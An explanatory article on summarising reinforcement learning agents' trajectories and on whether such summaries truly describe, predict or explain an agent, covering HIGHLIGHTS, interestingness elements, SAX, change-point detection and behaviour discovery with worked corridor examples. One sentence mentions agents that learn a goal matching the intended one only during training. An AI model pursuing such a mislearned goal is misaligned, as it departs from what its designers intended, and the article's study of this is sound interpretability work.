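# Explaining reinforcement learning agents by summarising their trajectories, and testing whether the explanations are true

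## What a summary of behaviour claims about an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, control robots and time traffic lights. Training usually produces a neural network, and nobody can tell by reading its weights what the agent will do next or why. People therefore often log the agent's runs, condense the logs into a short summary, such as a graph, a state machine, a few logical rules or a paragraph of English, and offer that summary as an explanation.

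A summary of an agent's behaviour can be true of the log and still wrong about the agent, depending on whether its author meant it to describe past runs, predict future ones, or explain why the agent acts as it does. A log is good evidence for a description of past runs, but it may be very poor evidence for a prediction or an explanation, even when the log is long and the summary fits it without error.

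### Agents, policies and trajectories

In a simple example, an agent starts in the first cell of a five-cell corridor, facing the far end. The last cell has an exit on the left. At each step the agent observes only whether there is a wall directly ahead, then chooses to go forward or left. Going left at the exit earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step earns 0, and going left anywhere else has no effect.

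The *state* is the full situation at a given moment, which here is the cell the agent is in. The agent receives only part of the state, called an *observation*. In each of the first four cells, it receives the same observation, "no wall ahead". Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes and remembers. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states (or observations), actions and rewards from one run. A well-trained agent's trajectory in this corridor has five steps, forward four times and then left, with a reward of 1 at the end.

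The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, and most methods multiply each reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the reward at the fifth step is multiplied by 0.9 four times, so the return is about 0.66. The *value function* gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows its policy, which is 0.66 in the first cell, 0.9 in the fourth and 1 in the last. The action-value function gives the expected return for taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards. Some summary methods use it to find the moments when a wrong action would reduce the expected return most.

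A *Markov chain* is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next, where those probabilities depend only on the current state. If the agent's actions depend only on its current cell, the agent and the corridor together form a Markov chain in which each cell leads to the next with probability 1. On a slippery floor, where one forward step in ten fails, each of the first four cells would lead to the next with probability 0.9 and back to itself with probability 0.1. If the agent has memory, the cells may not form a Markov chain, because its actions can also depend on what happened earlier.

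### From single decisions to strategies

One popular way to explain an agent is to explain a single decision. When the input is an image, a saliency map marks the regions that mattered most for the chosen action. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how far the agent's action preferences shift, and repeat this across the image. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 32 works on saliency maps. But a map of one frame does not show that the agent is halfway through a detour, or that it always collects the key before it tries the door. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe more generally that explanations of individual actions leave out subtasks and plans.

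A strategy shows up over many steps, and a log of that many steps is unreadable. A robot with twenty joint sensors, each read fifty times a second, produces 60,000 numbers a minute. *Time-series abstraction* replaces a long numerical trajectory with a shorter sequence of segments or symbols. In the corridor, it might turn five rows of data into "walk, turn". One can then build a graph or a set of rules from the symbols. The raw data now varies widely, as two systems from 2026 show. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model translates shell commands, tool calls and text output into a small alphabet of symbols, and a learning algorithm then infers a probabilistic state machine from the symbols. The method in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) starts from state-action pairs and searches for logical rules that approximate the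 policy.

Researchers on hierarchical reinforcement learning use a similar phrase, "temporal abstraction", for building agents that themselves choose among extended skills. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, point out that forces applied at a robot's joints are hard to interpret, whereas a person can follow a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". An observer who divides a log into such steps afterwards makes it just as readable, but the observer, not the agent, chose the steps. The agent may have no skill of reaching stairs, only a rule for choosing the next joint force, which it applied several thousand times.

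Researchers have not settled on one way to classify these methods. Milani and colleagues sort explanations by the part of the learning process they concern: the features behind a single action, the training experience and environment behind the learned behaviour, or the policy's long-term behaviour. Saulières sorts methods first by what they explain (a whole policy, a particular sequence, or a single action) and then by how they explain it. The two schemes differ even on basic cases, such as a decision tree fitted to imitate a neural network. Milani and colleagues place it under single actions, because each path through the tree explains one choice, while Saulières places it under policies, because the main product is a readable version of the whole policy. Claims about how much work exists at the "policy level" therefore depend heavily on the classification used.

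Summaries of trajectories fall mostly on the policy side of either scheme, but across several categories. Saulières lists nine works that approximate a policy with a graph and eight that group states into clusters a person can describe. His "policy summary" category is narrower than its name suggests and mostly covers selections of example runs or critical moments. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits this category because its method selects whole trajectories that show varied and unexpected behaviour and does not fit a simpler model to the policy. Below, "summary" is used more broadly to mean any finished account of behaviour built from trajectories.

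### Four claims

Suppose someone studies logs from the corridor and writes, "The agent walks to the end and turns left at the wall." This person might be claiming at least four things.

The most modest claim a summary can make is that the recorded runs went as described. Anyone with the log can check this. For example, one logged run in which the agent turned early refutes the claim that it never did. Every abstraction leaves out detail, though. If "walk" covers both a smooth advance and a stuttering one, the description doesn't distinguish them, and its author should say so.

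A prediction also covers runs that nobody has recorded yet, under the same conditions as the recorded ones. One can try to refute it by collecting new runs, withholding them from whoever builds the summary, and comparing its predictions with the agent's actions. The usual measure is *fidelity*, how closely the summary's predictions match what the agent does. A fidelity score should be compared with the score of a simple rule. In the corridor, the rule "always go forward" is right four times out of five, so a score of 80% does not show that a summary can predict turns.

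A summary can also make a claim about *response to intervention*, which is what the agent would do if someone deliberately set or shifted a variable rather than watching it vary. The sentence about the corridor is easily read as this kind of claim, since most readers will take "at the wall" to mean "because of the wall". If a tester moves the wall and the agent still turns in the same place, that reading is false, however many logged runs agree with the sentence. Milani and colleagues warn against presenting the correlations a method finds as causes in this way.

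The strongest claim concerns *mechanism*, the computation inside the agent that produces its actions. It says that something in the network represents the wall and causes the turn. Refuting this claim requires access to the network. For instance, a researcher might swap the internal states of two runs and find that the actions do not change to match. Milani and colleagues discuss methods that confuse behaviour with mechanism by converting a network with memory into a small state machine and then treating the machine as equivalent to the agent. They write that the agent acts as if it were following the machine, but does not behave that way internally.

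"Strongest" here refers to the evidence that each claim needs. A claim does not necessarily imply the ones before it. A researcher could be right about one circuit in a network and still predict the agent badly, because other circuits also affect the action. A summary can also describe and predict behaviour perfectly but fail the first time someone intervenes.

### Two agents, one log

Suppose two agents each run in the corridor. The first ignores its observations and counts its steps, going forward on the first four and left on every step after that. The second has no memory and goes left if there is a wall ahead, otherwise forward. In the original corridor, both go forward four times and then left, and their logs show the same actions, observations and rewards at every step.

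A graph of the five cells, with an arrow from each to the next, fits both agents' logs with perfect fidelity. So do the decision rules "wall ahead, turn left; otherwise go forward" and "turn left on the fifth step". Collecting ten thousand more runs would not distinguish between these summaries, because every run repeats the same five steps. In this corridor the agent always meets the wall on the fifth step, so no analysis of the logs can show whether it turns because of the wall or because of the step count.

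Moving the wall can, provided the exit moves with it. "F" stands for forward and "L" for left.

| Position of wall and exit | Agent that counts | Agent that turns at a wall |
|---|---|---|
| End of the fifth cell (original) | F F F F L, gets out | F F F F L, gets out |
| End of the seventh cell | F F F F L L L …, never gets out | F F F F F F L, gets out |
| End of the third cell | F F F F L, gets out after pushing at the wall twice | F F L, gets out |

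The short corridor is the more instructive of the two changes because it shows that even the right intervention can fail to distinguish two agents if the tester measures the wrong thing. Both agents get out, so a tester who recorded only success or failure would conclude that they were alike. But they differ in their actions and in how long they take.

It was also luck that the two agents could not be told apart from the log. On the slippery floor, the counting agent would sometimes lose a step, turn left one cell short of the exit and stay there, while the other agent would carry on to the wall. These random slips would have revealed the difference without a tester intervening. A saliency map made by blurring would also show the difference at the fifth step, because hiding the wall changes one agent's action but not the other's. Blurring is a small intervention, so a saliency map can contain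 evidence that a summary of the whole log lacks.

Training could not have distinguished the two agents either. Both earn a return of 0.66 in the original corridor, so the reward does not favour the one that responds to the wall. For the same reason, some agents learn a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

### What experiments from outside can settle

The wall test worked because the two agents behave differently in some situations. A third agent could turn at walls just as the second does, but also record whether it has taken an odd or even number of steps, without ever using that record. No corridor length would distinguish it from the second agent, even though their internal computations differ.

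Edward Moore worked out the general form of this problem in his 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines". Each of his machines has a finite set of internal states, a table that gives the next state for each state and input, and an output for each state. The experimenter feeds in a sequence of inputs and tries to work out how the machine works inside from the outputs alone. For an agent, the inputs are observations and the outputs are actions.

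Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) give a modern treatment in *Deterministic Automata*. Two states of a machine are equivalent if every input sequence, of whatever length, produces the same outputs from both. Merging all equivalent states gives a machine with the same behaviour. Calude and colleagues prove that no machine with that behaviour has fewer states, and that any other machine with equally few states differs only in how its states are labelled. Outputs therefore identify a machine only up to behavioural equivalence. Unlimited experiments can recover the smallest machine that behaves like the one being tested, but the outputs cannot show whether the tested machine is that one or a larger one.

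The simplest example from Calude and colleagues compares a machine with two states, both with output 0 and each leading only to itself, to a machine with a single such state. The extra state is redundant, like the unused note about odd and even steps. They also draw two ten-state machines that behave the same but are organised differently. Each can reproduce every output sequence of the other, but neither is a simplified copy of the other, because no matching of states, in either direction, preserves both the outputs and the steps from state to state.

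The result assumes a finite, deterministic machine whose table never changes. It also assumes that the experimenter can choose inputs freely, make them as long as needed, and try them from every starting state. Without some of these conditions, the experimenter learns less. With only one copy of the machine, for example, the experimenter may be unable to find out which state it started in, because an input that separates one pair of starting states can send another pair into the same state, after which no further input can separate them.

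The length of the tests also matters. For any finite set of tests, some machine passes them all and misbehaves one step later. If the number of states is capped, long enough tests can rule this out. Suppose two machines have N states between them, grouped by output. Looking one input further ahead either splits some group or shows that no group will ever split again, and there can be at most N groups. So if the two machines ever disagree from their starting states, they disagree on some input sequence shorter than N. This bound is useful for toy machines, but a network with a hundred memory units, each rounded to two values, has 2 to the power of 100 possible internal states, about 10 to the power of 30, and tests of that length are infeasible.

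A recorded log falls well short of Moore's conditions, because its inputs came from the environment and the agent's own actions, and nobody chose them to tell rival explanations apart. Deliberate tests come closer, and they can strongly support claims about prediction and response to intervention. That is enough for many purposes, such as predicting what a fixed agent will do, because a behaviourally equivalent agent would do the same. It stops being enough once the agent changes, because further training might connect the unused note about odd and even steps to the choice of action, and two agents that no test could tell apart would then behave differently. Researchers who have a trained network's weights can look inside it for such a note, which Moore's experimenter could not do, so they can still test the claim about mechanism.

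## Recording trajectories and choosing what to measure

If a log of an agent moving through a corridor records only its actions, such as "forward four times, then left", no later analysis can show from it that there was a wall. Before abstracting the trajectories, researchers therefore have to decide which variables to record, which version of the agent to run, where to start it and how many times to run it, and these decisions limit every later explanation.

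### What a log can hold

An outside observer can record the observation, action and reward at each step. Any other data must come from the agent's own networks, and what is available depends on how the agent learned. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023), a toolkit for analysing trained agents, groups these internal data by family of algorithm. Policy-gradient methods give a probability for each action, value-based methods give a value for each state or action, model-based methods predict the next state and reward, and distributional methods estimate the whole spread of possible returns. An agent with memory also has a hidden state, the numbers it carries from one step to the next. If the log omits those numbers, a reader cannot tell why the agent acted differently on two identical observations.

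When a variable is missing, substituting another can change what a score measures. IxDRL's "riskiness" score is meant to identify moments when the wrong action would have serious consequences, and the natural way to compute it is to subtract the worst action's value from the best action's. But Sequeira and Gervasio used a policy-gradient algorithm that didn't provide action values, so they took the difference in probability between the two most probable actions, doubled it and subtracted 1. This measures how strongly the agent prefers its first choice to its second. An agent that gives probability 0.5 each to a safe move and a fatal one would score −1, the lowest possible riskiness. They concede that the substitute is usually close to their separate confidence score.

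### Which policy, which starts, how many runs

During training, an agent tries actions that its final policy would not choose. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) logged 2,000 training episodes and 2,000 test episodes for each of three agents playing a version of the video game Frogger. They judged how predictable an agent was in each state by counting its actions there over all 4,000 episodes. They included the training episodes to keep traces of what had been hard to learn.

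Such a count does not describe the final policy. Suppose an agent chooses at random between going forward and one other action on 1,000 visits during training, then goes forward on all 1,000 visits afterwards. In the pooled log, it goes forward 75% of the time. Normalised entropy, which runs from 0 (fully predictable) to 1 (random), is 0.81 for the pooled log and 0 for the final policy. Logging the training stage with each episode lets a reader separate the final policy's behaviour from behaviour during training. Sequeira and Gervasio did keep exploratory mistakes out of the video clips they showed to people, by taking the clips only from test episodes.

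Starting positions matter as much. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) points out that clips chosen from runs in the training environment often reveal little about how the agent behaves from different starting positions. Its method uses a second, exploratory policy to steer the agent to unfamiliar positions before the original policy takes over. This guarantees that the agent could reach those positions, unlike editing the simulator to place it somewhere new.

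Recording more episodes makes the log more likely to contain rare events. If an event occurs in one episode out of a hundred, a log of 50 independent episodes has about a 60% chance of not containing it, while a log of 2,000 will almost certainly contain it. If an event never occurs in 50 episodes, we can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 6% of episodes. With 2,000 episodes, that bound falls to 0.15%. Both bounds hold only for the same policy and the same mix of starting positions.

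### Features written by hand

Raw states are usually hard for people to read, so most methods first convert them into features. Explanations are then limited to what those features capture. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) built a tool that answers questions about an agent using only such features. For an agent recommending HIV drugs, these included the number of infected lymphocytes. The researchers required every feature to make sense to a domain expert, and left out games played from pixels because turning pixels into readable features was still an open problem.

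Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, wrote their vocabulary by hand. Their agent moves on an eight-by-eight grid, where it should collect three fuel pods and reach a goal while an adversary chases it. They computed 132 "experiential features" at every step from the raw state, which is four grids of positions. The features are locations, distances, and yes-or-no comparisons between distances, such as whether the agent is further from the goal than the adversary is.

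They also defined *milestones*, the notable events in a run: reaching a fuel pod, reaching the goal, or being caught. They gave each step one of seven "strategy" labels, based on the next milestone reached, and trained a decision tree to predict the label from the features. One learned rule is that the agent goes straight for the goal when it is closer to the goal than to the fuel pod nearest the goal.

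The tree could find that rule because someone had already recorded the distances the rule compares. The agent searches through possible sequences of moves, uses a learned model of the world to predict where each leads, ranks them by reward and takes the first move of the best one. This procedure doesn't compare two distances, so the rule may describe the agent's choices well, but it would be wrong as a claim about mechanism. We can tell because Acharya and colleagues built the agent and explain how it plans.

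The labels also depend on hindsight. If the agent heads for fuel and meets the adversary on the way, the run gets the label "agent caught", which describes an outcome rather than a strategy. Acharya and colleagues say they use the word "strategy" loosely, and they excluded failed episodes when fitting the strategy tree. The tree therefore describes only what the agent does in successful runs, and someone watching a run in progress does not yet know whether it will succeed.

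On test data, the tree that predicts success or failure from the starting position was right 86.9% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on each outcome so that the more common one doesn't dominate, was only 65.9%. These figures imply that it recognised the rarer outcome 32% to 45% of the times it occurred. For strategies, accuracy was 78.4% and balanced accuracy was 43.6%. Acharya and colleagues attribute the gap to strategies that occurred too rarely for the tree to learn their conditions.

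They repeated the exercise with "imagined" trajectories, which the agent's world model generated without running the real environment. Strategy accuracy on the same real test data fell only slightly, to 75.5%, but the conditions in the tree appeared in a different order. A summary of imagined runs may therefore describe quirks of the world model, so logs should mark which trajectories are real.

### Features learned from the screen

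Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024), in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided hand-written features by training a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses each game image into a short list of numbers and the other reconstructs the image from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes the numbers towards a simple standard distribution. They used a variant that gives the penalty a weight above 1, which encourages each number to track a separate aspect of the image, although they note that some of the numbers have no clear meaning.

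They then grouped images that were close both in these numbers and in time, and decoded the median of each group back into a picture. The result is a short storyboard of major states. Because the features come from the screen, the same method works for agents of very different designs, and Takagi and colleagues applied it to six, but the features need not match anything the agent uses. The reconstruction error is measured pixel by pixel, so a ball a few pixels wide may contribute less to it than a large patch of background, even when the game depends on the ball.

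In a pilot study, nine people with computer science backgrounds watched an animation of play and tried to find the matching run among six, shown either as storyboards or as full animations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays in any of the five games. This is weak evidence that the storyboards preserve what matters, because with nine answers per display for each game, even nine correct against five would not have been significant. One participant complained that so many frames were missing that it took "a mental leap" to connect the clusters to the game.

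Hand-written features at least have names, and a reader can see which ones are missing. To interpret learned features, someone has to look at decoded pictures and guess what each feature represents.

### Choosing moments by importance

Even with good features, nobody will watch 2,000 episodes. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing people a handful of clips around the states where the choice of action matters most. They score each state *s* by the gap between the agent's best and worst action values:

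I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), taken over the actions *a*.

Suppose we add a pit to the left of the third cell in the corridor, keeping the agent that turns at the wall and the discount factor of 0.9. Entering the pit ends the run with a reward of −1. The agent never turns at the third cell, so the values of the cells don't change. Going left from a cell with no pit or exit to its left wastes a step, as does pushing against the end wall.

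| Cell | Q(forward) | Q(left) | I(s) | I(s) with a "quit" action worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 1.66 |
| 3, beside the pit | 0.81 | −1.00 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.90 |
| 5, at the exit | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

With the two original actions, the cell beside the pit ranks first by a wide margin, and a one-clip summary would centre on it. The last column adds a third action that ends the run from any cell with a reward of −1. The agent never takes this action and behaves as before, but the exit now ranks first and the cell beside the pit third. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness, noting that when many actions are available, the worst one may be something no agent would consider.

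The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent for 50 simulated games and keeps the five highest-scoring moments, each in a clip of 40 steps. When a new state scores higher than the lowest-scoring one kept, its clip replaces that state's clip. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the new state with the most similar one already kept, to avoid filling the summary with near-identical clips.

The test of the clips used three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 on average. Forty people saw clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. Their odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when the 400-episode agent faced the 2,000-episode one. In a second experiment,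 48 people did better with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with plain HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, but there was no significant difference on the others.

These are good results for picking the better of two agents, but they do not show that viewers could predict what either agent would do next, which Amir and Amir list as a measure for future work. Viewers' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard point of comparison, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline in a user study.

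### Interestingness elements

Importance scores identify only high-stakes moments. In the Frogger study, Sequeira and Gervasio added other criteria, which they call *interestingness elements*, for choosing moments to show. They select states the agent visits very often or very rarely, and states where its actions are very predictable or very varied. They also select local maxima, which are worth at least as much as every state the agent has been observed to reach next, and local minima, which are worth no more than any of those next states. The last element is the most likely path from a minimum to a maximum, which shows the agent recovering from a bad situation.

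The three frogs had to cross a road and then a river to reach lily pads. One had well-tuned vision and reached level 4.6 on average. Another saw cars from too far away, hesitated and reached level 2.0. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for drowning, compared with 200 for the others, and never left level 1. After quality checks, 77 people remained, and each watched clips of all three frogs chosen by six of eleven methods. They rated how far each frog could get and how much help it needed. Sequeira and Gervasio compared the pattern of ratings across the frogs with the frogs' actual performance, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the greatest possible mismatch.

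| Clips shown | Who reaches high levels | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare states only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Minima only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One of each element | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One path from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Viewers who saw only frequent states ranked accurately on one question but were badly misled on the other, and the pattern was reversed for rare states. Showing one clip of every kind led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence. The single path did surprisingly well for one clip. But each way of choosing clips drew only about 42 responses, and there were only three frogs, so the ordering of the methods may not hold in other games.

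### How a selection misleads

A summary of important moments deliberately shows extreme situations. A viewer of the corridor summary sees the agent walk past a pit and may conclude that it spends its time avoiding pits, when it passes one only once per run. The summary may mislead in this way if the chosen states are rare in the log or have values far from the average. Visit counts can be used to detect this problem, and Amir and Amir suggest also showing viewers how often each situation occurs, beside its clip. They also warn that a poorly trained agent's own action values may not identify the states people would consider important.

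Summaries of extreme moments can also hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) observes that agents of very different ability can produce similar HIGHLIGHTS summaries if they act alike in the most important states. Recording the return of every episode would reveal the difference in ability. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) checks coverage more directly. It trains networks to estimate the agent's action values from the summary's trajectories alone, then scores them on held-out trajectories. A low score suggests that the summary omits something found in the rest of the log, though a network may not learn from clips as a person does.

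Situations that never enter the log are harder to notice, because a place the agent avoids looks the same as a place where it has no trouble. The frog with the drowning penalty died in the river 0 times in 2,000 test games, against 2,395 times for the best frog, because it never jumped in. Sequeira and Gervasio used deaths per region as the correct answer for where each frog needed practice. By that measure this frog needed no practice on the river, although they write that jumping onto the logs was its greatest difficulty. A viewer who spotted the problem would have been marked wrong, which may partly explain why every way of choosing clips scored badly for this frog on that question, with mismatches from 0.44 to 0.80. Logging attempts as well as deaths would have shown that the frog was avoiding the river.

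A viewer can also mistake something the environment does for the agent's behaviour. In Frogger, a log carries the frog sideways while the frog sits still, and a new frog appears at the bottom of the screen after each success. Someone who sees only the positions might report that the agent "drifts along the river" and "returns to the start after scoring". Recording each chosen action separately from the movement that follows reveals the first mistake.

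A *null baseline* runs the same analysis where there is no learned behaviour to find, for instance on a policy that picks actions at random. Any pattern that also appears there can be explained without a learned policy. But a random policy will seldom get the frog across the road, let alone score, so its runs may contain no cases of the frog returning to the bottom after scoring. If the log includes saved copies of the simulator's state, a tester can start the random policy from positions the trained agent reached, such as one hop short of a lily pad, and see that a new frog appears at the bottom whichever policy made the final jump.

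## Cutting trajectories into segments and symbols

Even a well-chosen log is a long table of numbers, while a graph or a logical rule needs a short sequence of symbols. Converting the log requires deciding where each stretch of behaviour ends and which stretches count as the same. The simplest method uses equal windows and thresholds set in advance. Other methods estimate the boundaries or the symbols from the log. All of them have settings, and a poor setting can erase a real pattern or produce one that the agent never showed.

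### Letters for equal windows

*A Symbolic Representation of Time Series, with Implications for Streaming Algorithms* (Lin, Keogh and colleagues, 2003) introduced *symbolic aggregate approximation* (SAX). The analyst first normalises the series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then cuts it into windows of equal length and averages each one. The analyst then assigns each average a letter, using thresholds that split a standard normal distribution into equally likely parts. For three letters, the thresholds are −0.43 and 0.43, so averages below −0.43 become "a", those above 0.43 become "c", and the rest become "b".

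Suppose a robot's knee angle, in degrees, repeats the sequence 20, 40, 60, 40 three times. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 14.1. With windows of two readings, the averages alternate between 30 and 50, which normalise to −0.71 and 0.71. SAX produces "acacac", which a reader can correctly interpret as a knee swinging back and forth. Other window sizes give different words for the same readings.

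| Readings per window | Window averages | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 40, … | abcbabcbabcb |
| 2 | 30, 50, 30, 50, 30, 50 | acacac |
| 3 | 40, 33.3, 40, 46.7 | babc |
| 4 | 40, 40, 40 | bbb |

With windows of three readings, the letters repeat only every twelve readings, although the knee's motion repeats every four. Someone who saw only the letters would report a slow swing that does not exist. With windows of four, each window covers exactly one swing, so the knee appears still.

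Normalising each run separately can also mislead, because a knee that moves only between 39 and 41 degrees gets the same letters as one that swings between 20 and 60. Using one mean and one standard deviation for the whole log avoids this. Averaging also pulls values towards the mean, so with long windows the middle letters turn up more often than the thresholds are meant to produce.

SAX also handles one variable at a time. With three letters per joint, a robot with twenty joints has 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) possible combinations in each window, so few would recur.

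Lin and colleagues designed SAX for searching and mining large collections of time series. They proved that their distance between two words never exceeds the distance between the two normalised series, so a search that discards distant words cannot lose a close match. The guarantee covers only the recorded numbers, not whether two stretches came from the same decision rule. An analyst could run SAX unchanged on an agent's joint log, but Acharya and colleagues and Takagi and colleagues, for example, summarised their agents with hand-written or learned features instead.

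### Boundaries where the data change

Equal windows can contain the end of one manoeuvre and the start of another, because their boundaries don't depend on what the agent is doing. *Change-point detection* looks for the times when the pattern in the data changes. A common version picks the boundaries that minimise the error within segments plus a fixed penalty for each segment.

Suppose a robot's speed reads 1, 2, 1, 2, 6, 7, 6, 7. A single segment covering all eight readings has a mean of 4 and a total squared error of 52. Cutting the series in the middle gives two segments with means of 1.5 and 6.5 and reduces the total error to 2, so the cut is worth making if the penalty per cut is below 50. Further cuts reduce the error by at most a third of a unit each. Any penalty between one third and 50 therefore gives the same single boundary, which is good evidence that the boundary reflects the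 data rather than the choice of penalty.

A computer can find the best set of boundaries without trying every combination. Let C(s, t) be the error of a segment that runs from reading s + 1 to reading t, let β be the penalty, and let F(t) be the lowest total cost for the first t readings, with F(0) = 0. Then

F(t) = min [ F(s) + C(s, t) + β ], taken over all s < t.

The program computes F for one reading, then two, and so on to the end, and remembers which s was best each time.

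The cost function determines which changes the method can find. The version above detects changes in the mean, so it would miss a knee that began to swing twice as fast around the same average angle. In *Constructing Skill Trees for Reinforcement Learning Agents from Demonstration Trajectories*, Konidaris, Kuindersma and colleagues (2010) based the cost on the return instead, fitting the return from each point onwards with a simple function of a few features. They placed a boundary wherever a different set of features fitted better or one function could no longer fit the whole stretch. However, they wanted to give an agent reusable skills, not to explain a policy it already had.

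### Modes that recur

A *hidden Markov model* finds the boundaries between stretches of behaviour and also identifies which stretches are of the same type, which change points alone do not show. It assumes that the agent is always in one of a few modes, that the modes form a Markov chain, and that each mode produces readings with its own probabilities. One standard algorithm adjusts the model's probabilities step by step to raise the probability the model gives the log, and another finds the most probable sequence of modes. The modes are called hidden because the log does not record them. They are part of the analyst's model and need not match anything in the agent's memory.

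Suppose a model of a walking robot has two modes. In the "moving" mode, 80% of readings are fast and 20% are slow, and in the "stuck" mode the figures are reversed. The robot stays in its current mode from one reading to the next with probability 0.9. If one slow reading appears among many fast ones, a brief stuck period would explain it four times as well as the moving mode would. But getting stuck and recovering requires two switches, each with probability 0.1, instead of two stays, each with probability 0.9, so that sequence of modes is 81 times less likely. The model therefore treats the slow reading as noise.

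Each slow reading multiplies the evidence for "stuck" by four, giving 64 after three readings and 256 after four. A slowdown must therefore last at least four readings to outweigh the factor of 81 and get its own label. This is useful if short slowdowns are sensor noise, but it would leave a real three-reading stutter unlabelled.

The analyst usually has to choose the number of modes. Fit to the log alone cannot determine this number, because adding modes never makes the best possible fit worse, and even random noise can be split into several modes. *Learning and Generalization of Complex Tasks from Unstructured Demonstrations* (Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues, 2012) uses a variant that infers the number of modes from the data. It segments demonstrations that people gave to a robot to teach it skills.

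### Behaviours from a learned codebook

In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (preprint, March 2025), Rishav, Nath and colleagues note that most research on discovering behaviours aims to train better agents. They instead look for behaviours that people can interpret, using a fixed dataset of trajectories from partly trained agents. They train a new policy on the whole dataset and explain each of its actions by pointing to a type of behaviour in the data.

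The first stage uses a *vector-quantised variational autoencoder*, or VQ-VAE, which compresses its input into vectors, called codes, from a learned list, the *codebook*. The compressing network, or encoder, is a transformer that reads a sequence of up to 50 or 60 state-action pairs. At each step it produces a vector z that depends only on that step and earlier ones. The VQ-VAE then replaces z with the nearest code. If z is (0.9, 0.2) and the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared distances are 0.05 and 1.45, so z becomes (1, 0). The real vectors have 128 numbers each. A second network, the decoder, predicts the following states from the chosen codes.

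Training minimises a total loss of

L = L_recon + α L_vq, where L_vq = ‖z − sg(c)‖² + ‖sg(z) − c‖².

L_recon is the squared error of the predicted states, c is the chosen code, and α sets the balance between the two parts. During training, whatever is inside the brackets of sg, for "stop gradient", is treated as a constant. The term with sg(c) therefore moves the encoder's output z towards the code, and the term with sg(z) moves the code towards the output.

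This loss favours codes that help predict what happens next, which depends on the environment as well as the agent. A code can therefore represent something that happens to the agent. For example, one of the groups that Rishav and colleagues found in the submarine game Seaquest is labelled "agent killed".

Similar behaviours can receive different codes because of small differences in what came before them, so the second stage merges codes into larger groups. Rishav and colleagues build a graph with one node per code. The weight of the edge from code i to code j is the normalised frequency with which j follows i in the data, plus λ times the squared distance between the two codes. They add the weights in both directions to get a matrix S of pairwise similarities, then apply *spectral clustering*, which looks for groups of strongly connected nodes that have only weak connections to other groups.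 The method computes D − S, where D is the diagonal matrix of each node's total similarity. Eigenvectors of D − S with small eigenvalues take similar values at strongly connected nodes, so they serve as coordinates for k-means, an ordinary clustering algorithm. The largest gap between successive eigenvalues sets the number of clusters.

In the last stage, they train a separate policy for each cluster to imitate the actions in that cluster's segments. To explain an action, they compare it with what each imitator would do in the same state and name the cluster whose imitator comes closest. The comparison uses mean squared error for continuous actions and cross-entropy between action probabilities for discrete ones.

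They tried the method on Seaquest, HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner), and MiniGridTwoGoalsLava (a small grid world they built with lava and two goals).

| Environment | Codes | λ | Clusters | Some of the cluster labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGridTwoGoalsLava | 16 | 0.4 | 12 | crossing lava; stuck at obstacle/wall; transition stage (used twice) |
| HalfCheetah | 128 | 0.7 | 10 | falling with recovery; bounding gait; initial states of sequence |
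| Seaquest | 128 | 0.6 | 10 | filling oxygen; moving left; exploration variety (used three times) |

In the grid world, codebooks of 16, 32, 64 and 128 codes gave nearly the same reconstruction error, but the larger codebooks left a greater share of their codes unused, so the grid-world experiments used 16. For HalfCheetah, 128 codes gave the best occupancy.

### Are the discovered behaviours real?

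Rishav and colleagues write that the distance term in the edge weight ensures that behaviours with similar representations end up together. But as printed in the preprint, the term grows with distance, and spectral clustering keeps together the pairs with the largest weights, so the term favours grouping dissimilar behaviours. Consider three codes on a line, at 0, 0.1 and 1, with no recorded transitions between them and λ set to 0.4. The weight between the codes at 0 and 0.1 is 0.004, while the weight between the codes at 0 and 1 is 0.4. A weight that shrinks with distance would do what the text describes. The printed formula may be only a misprint. The code is public, so readers can check which formula it uses.

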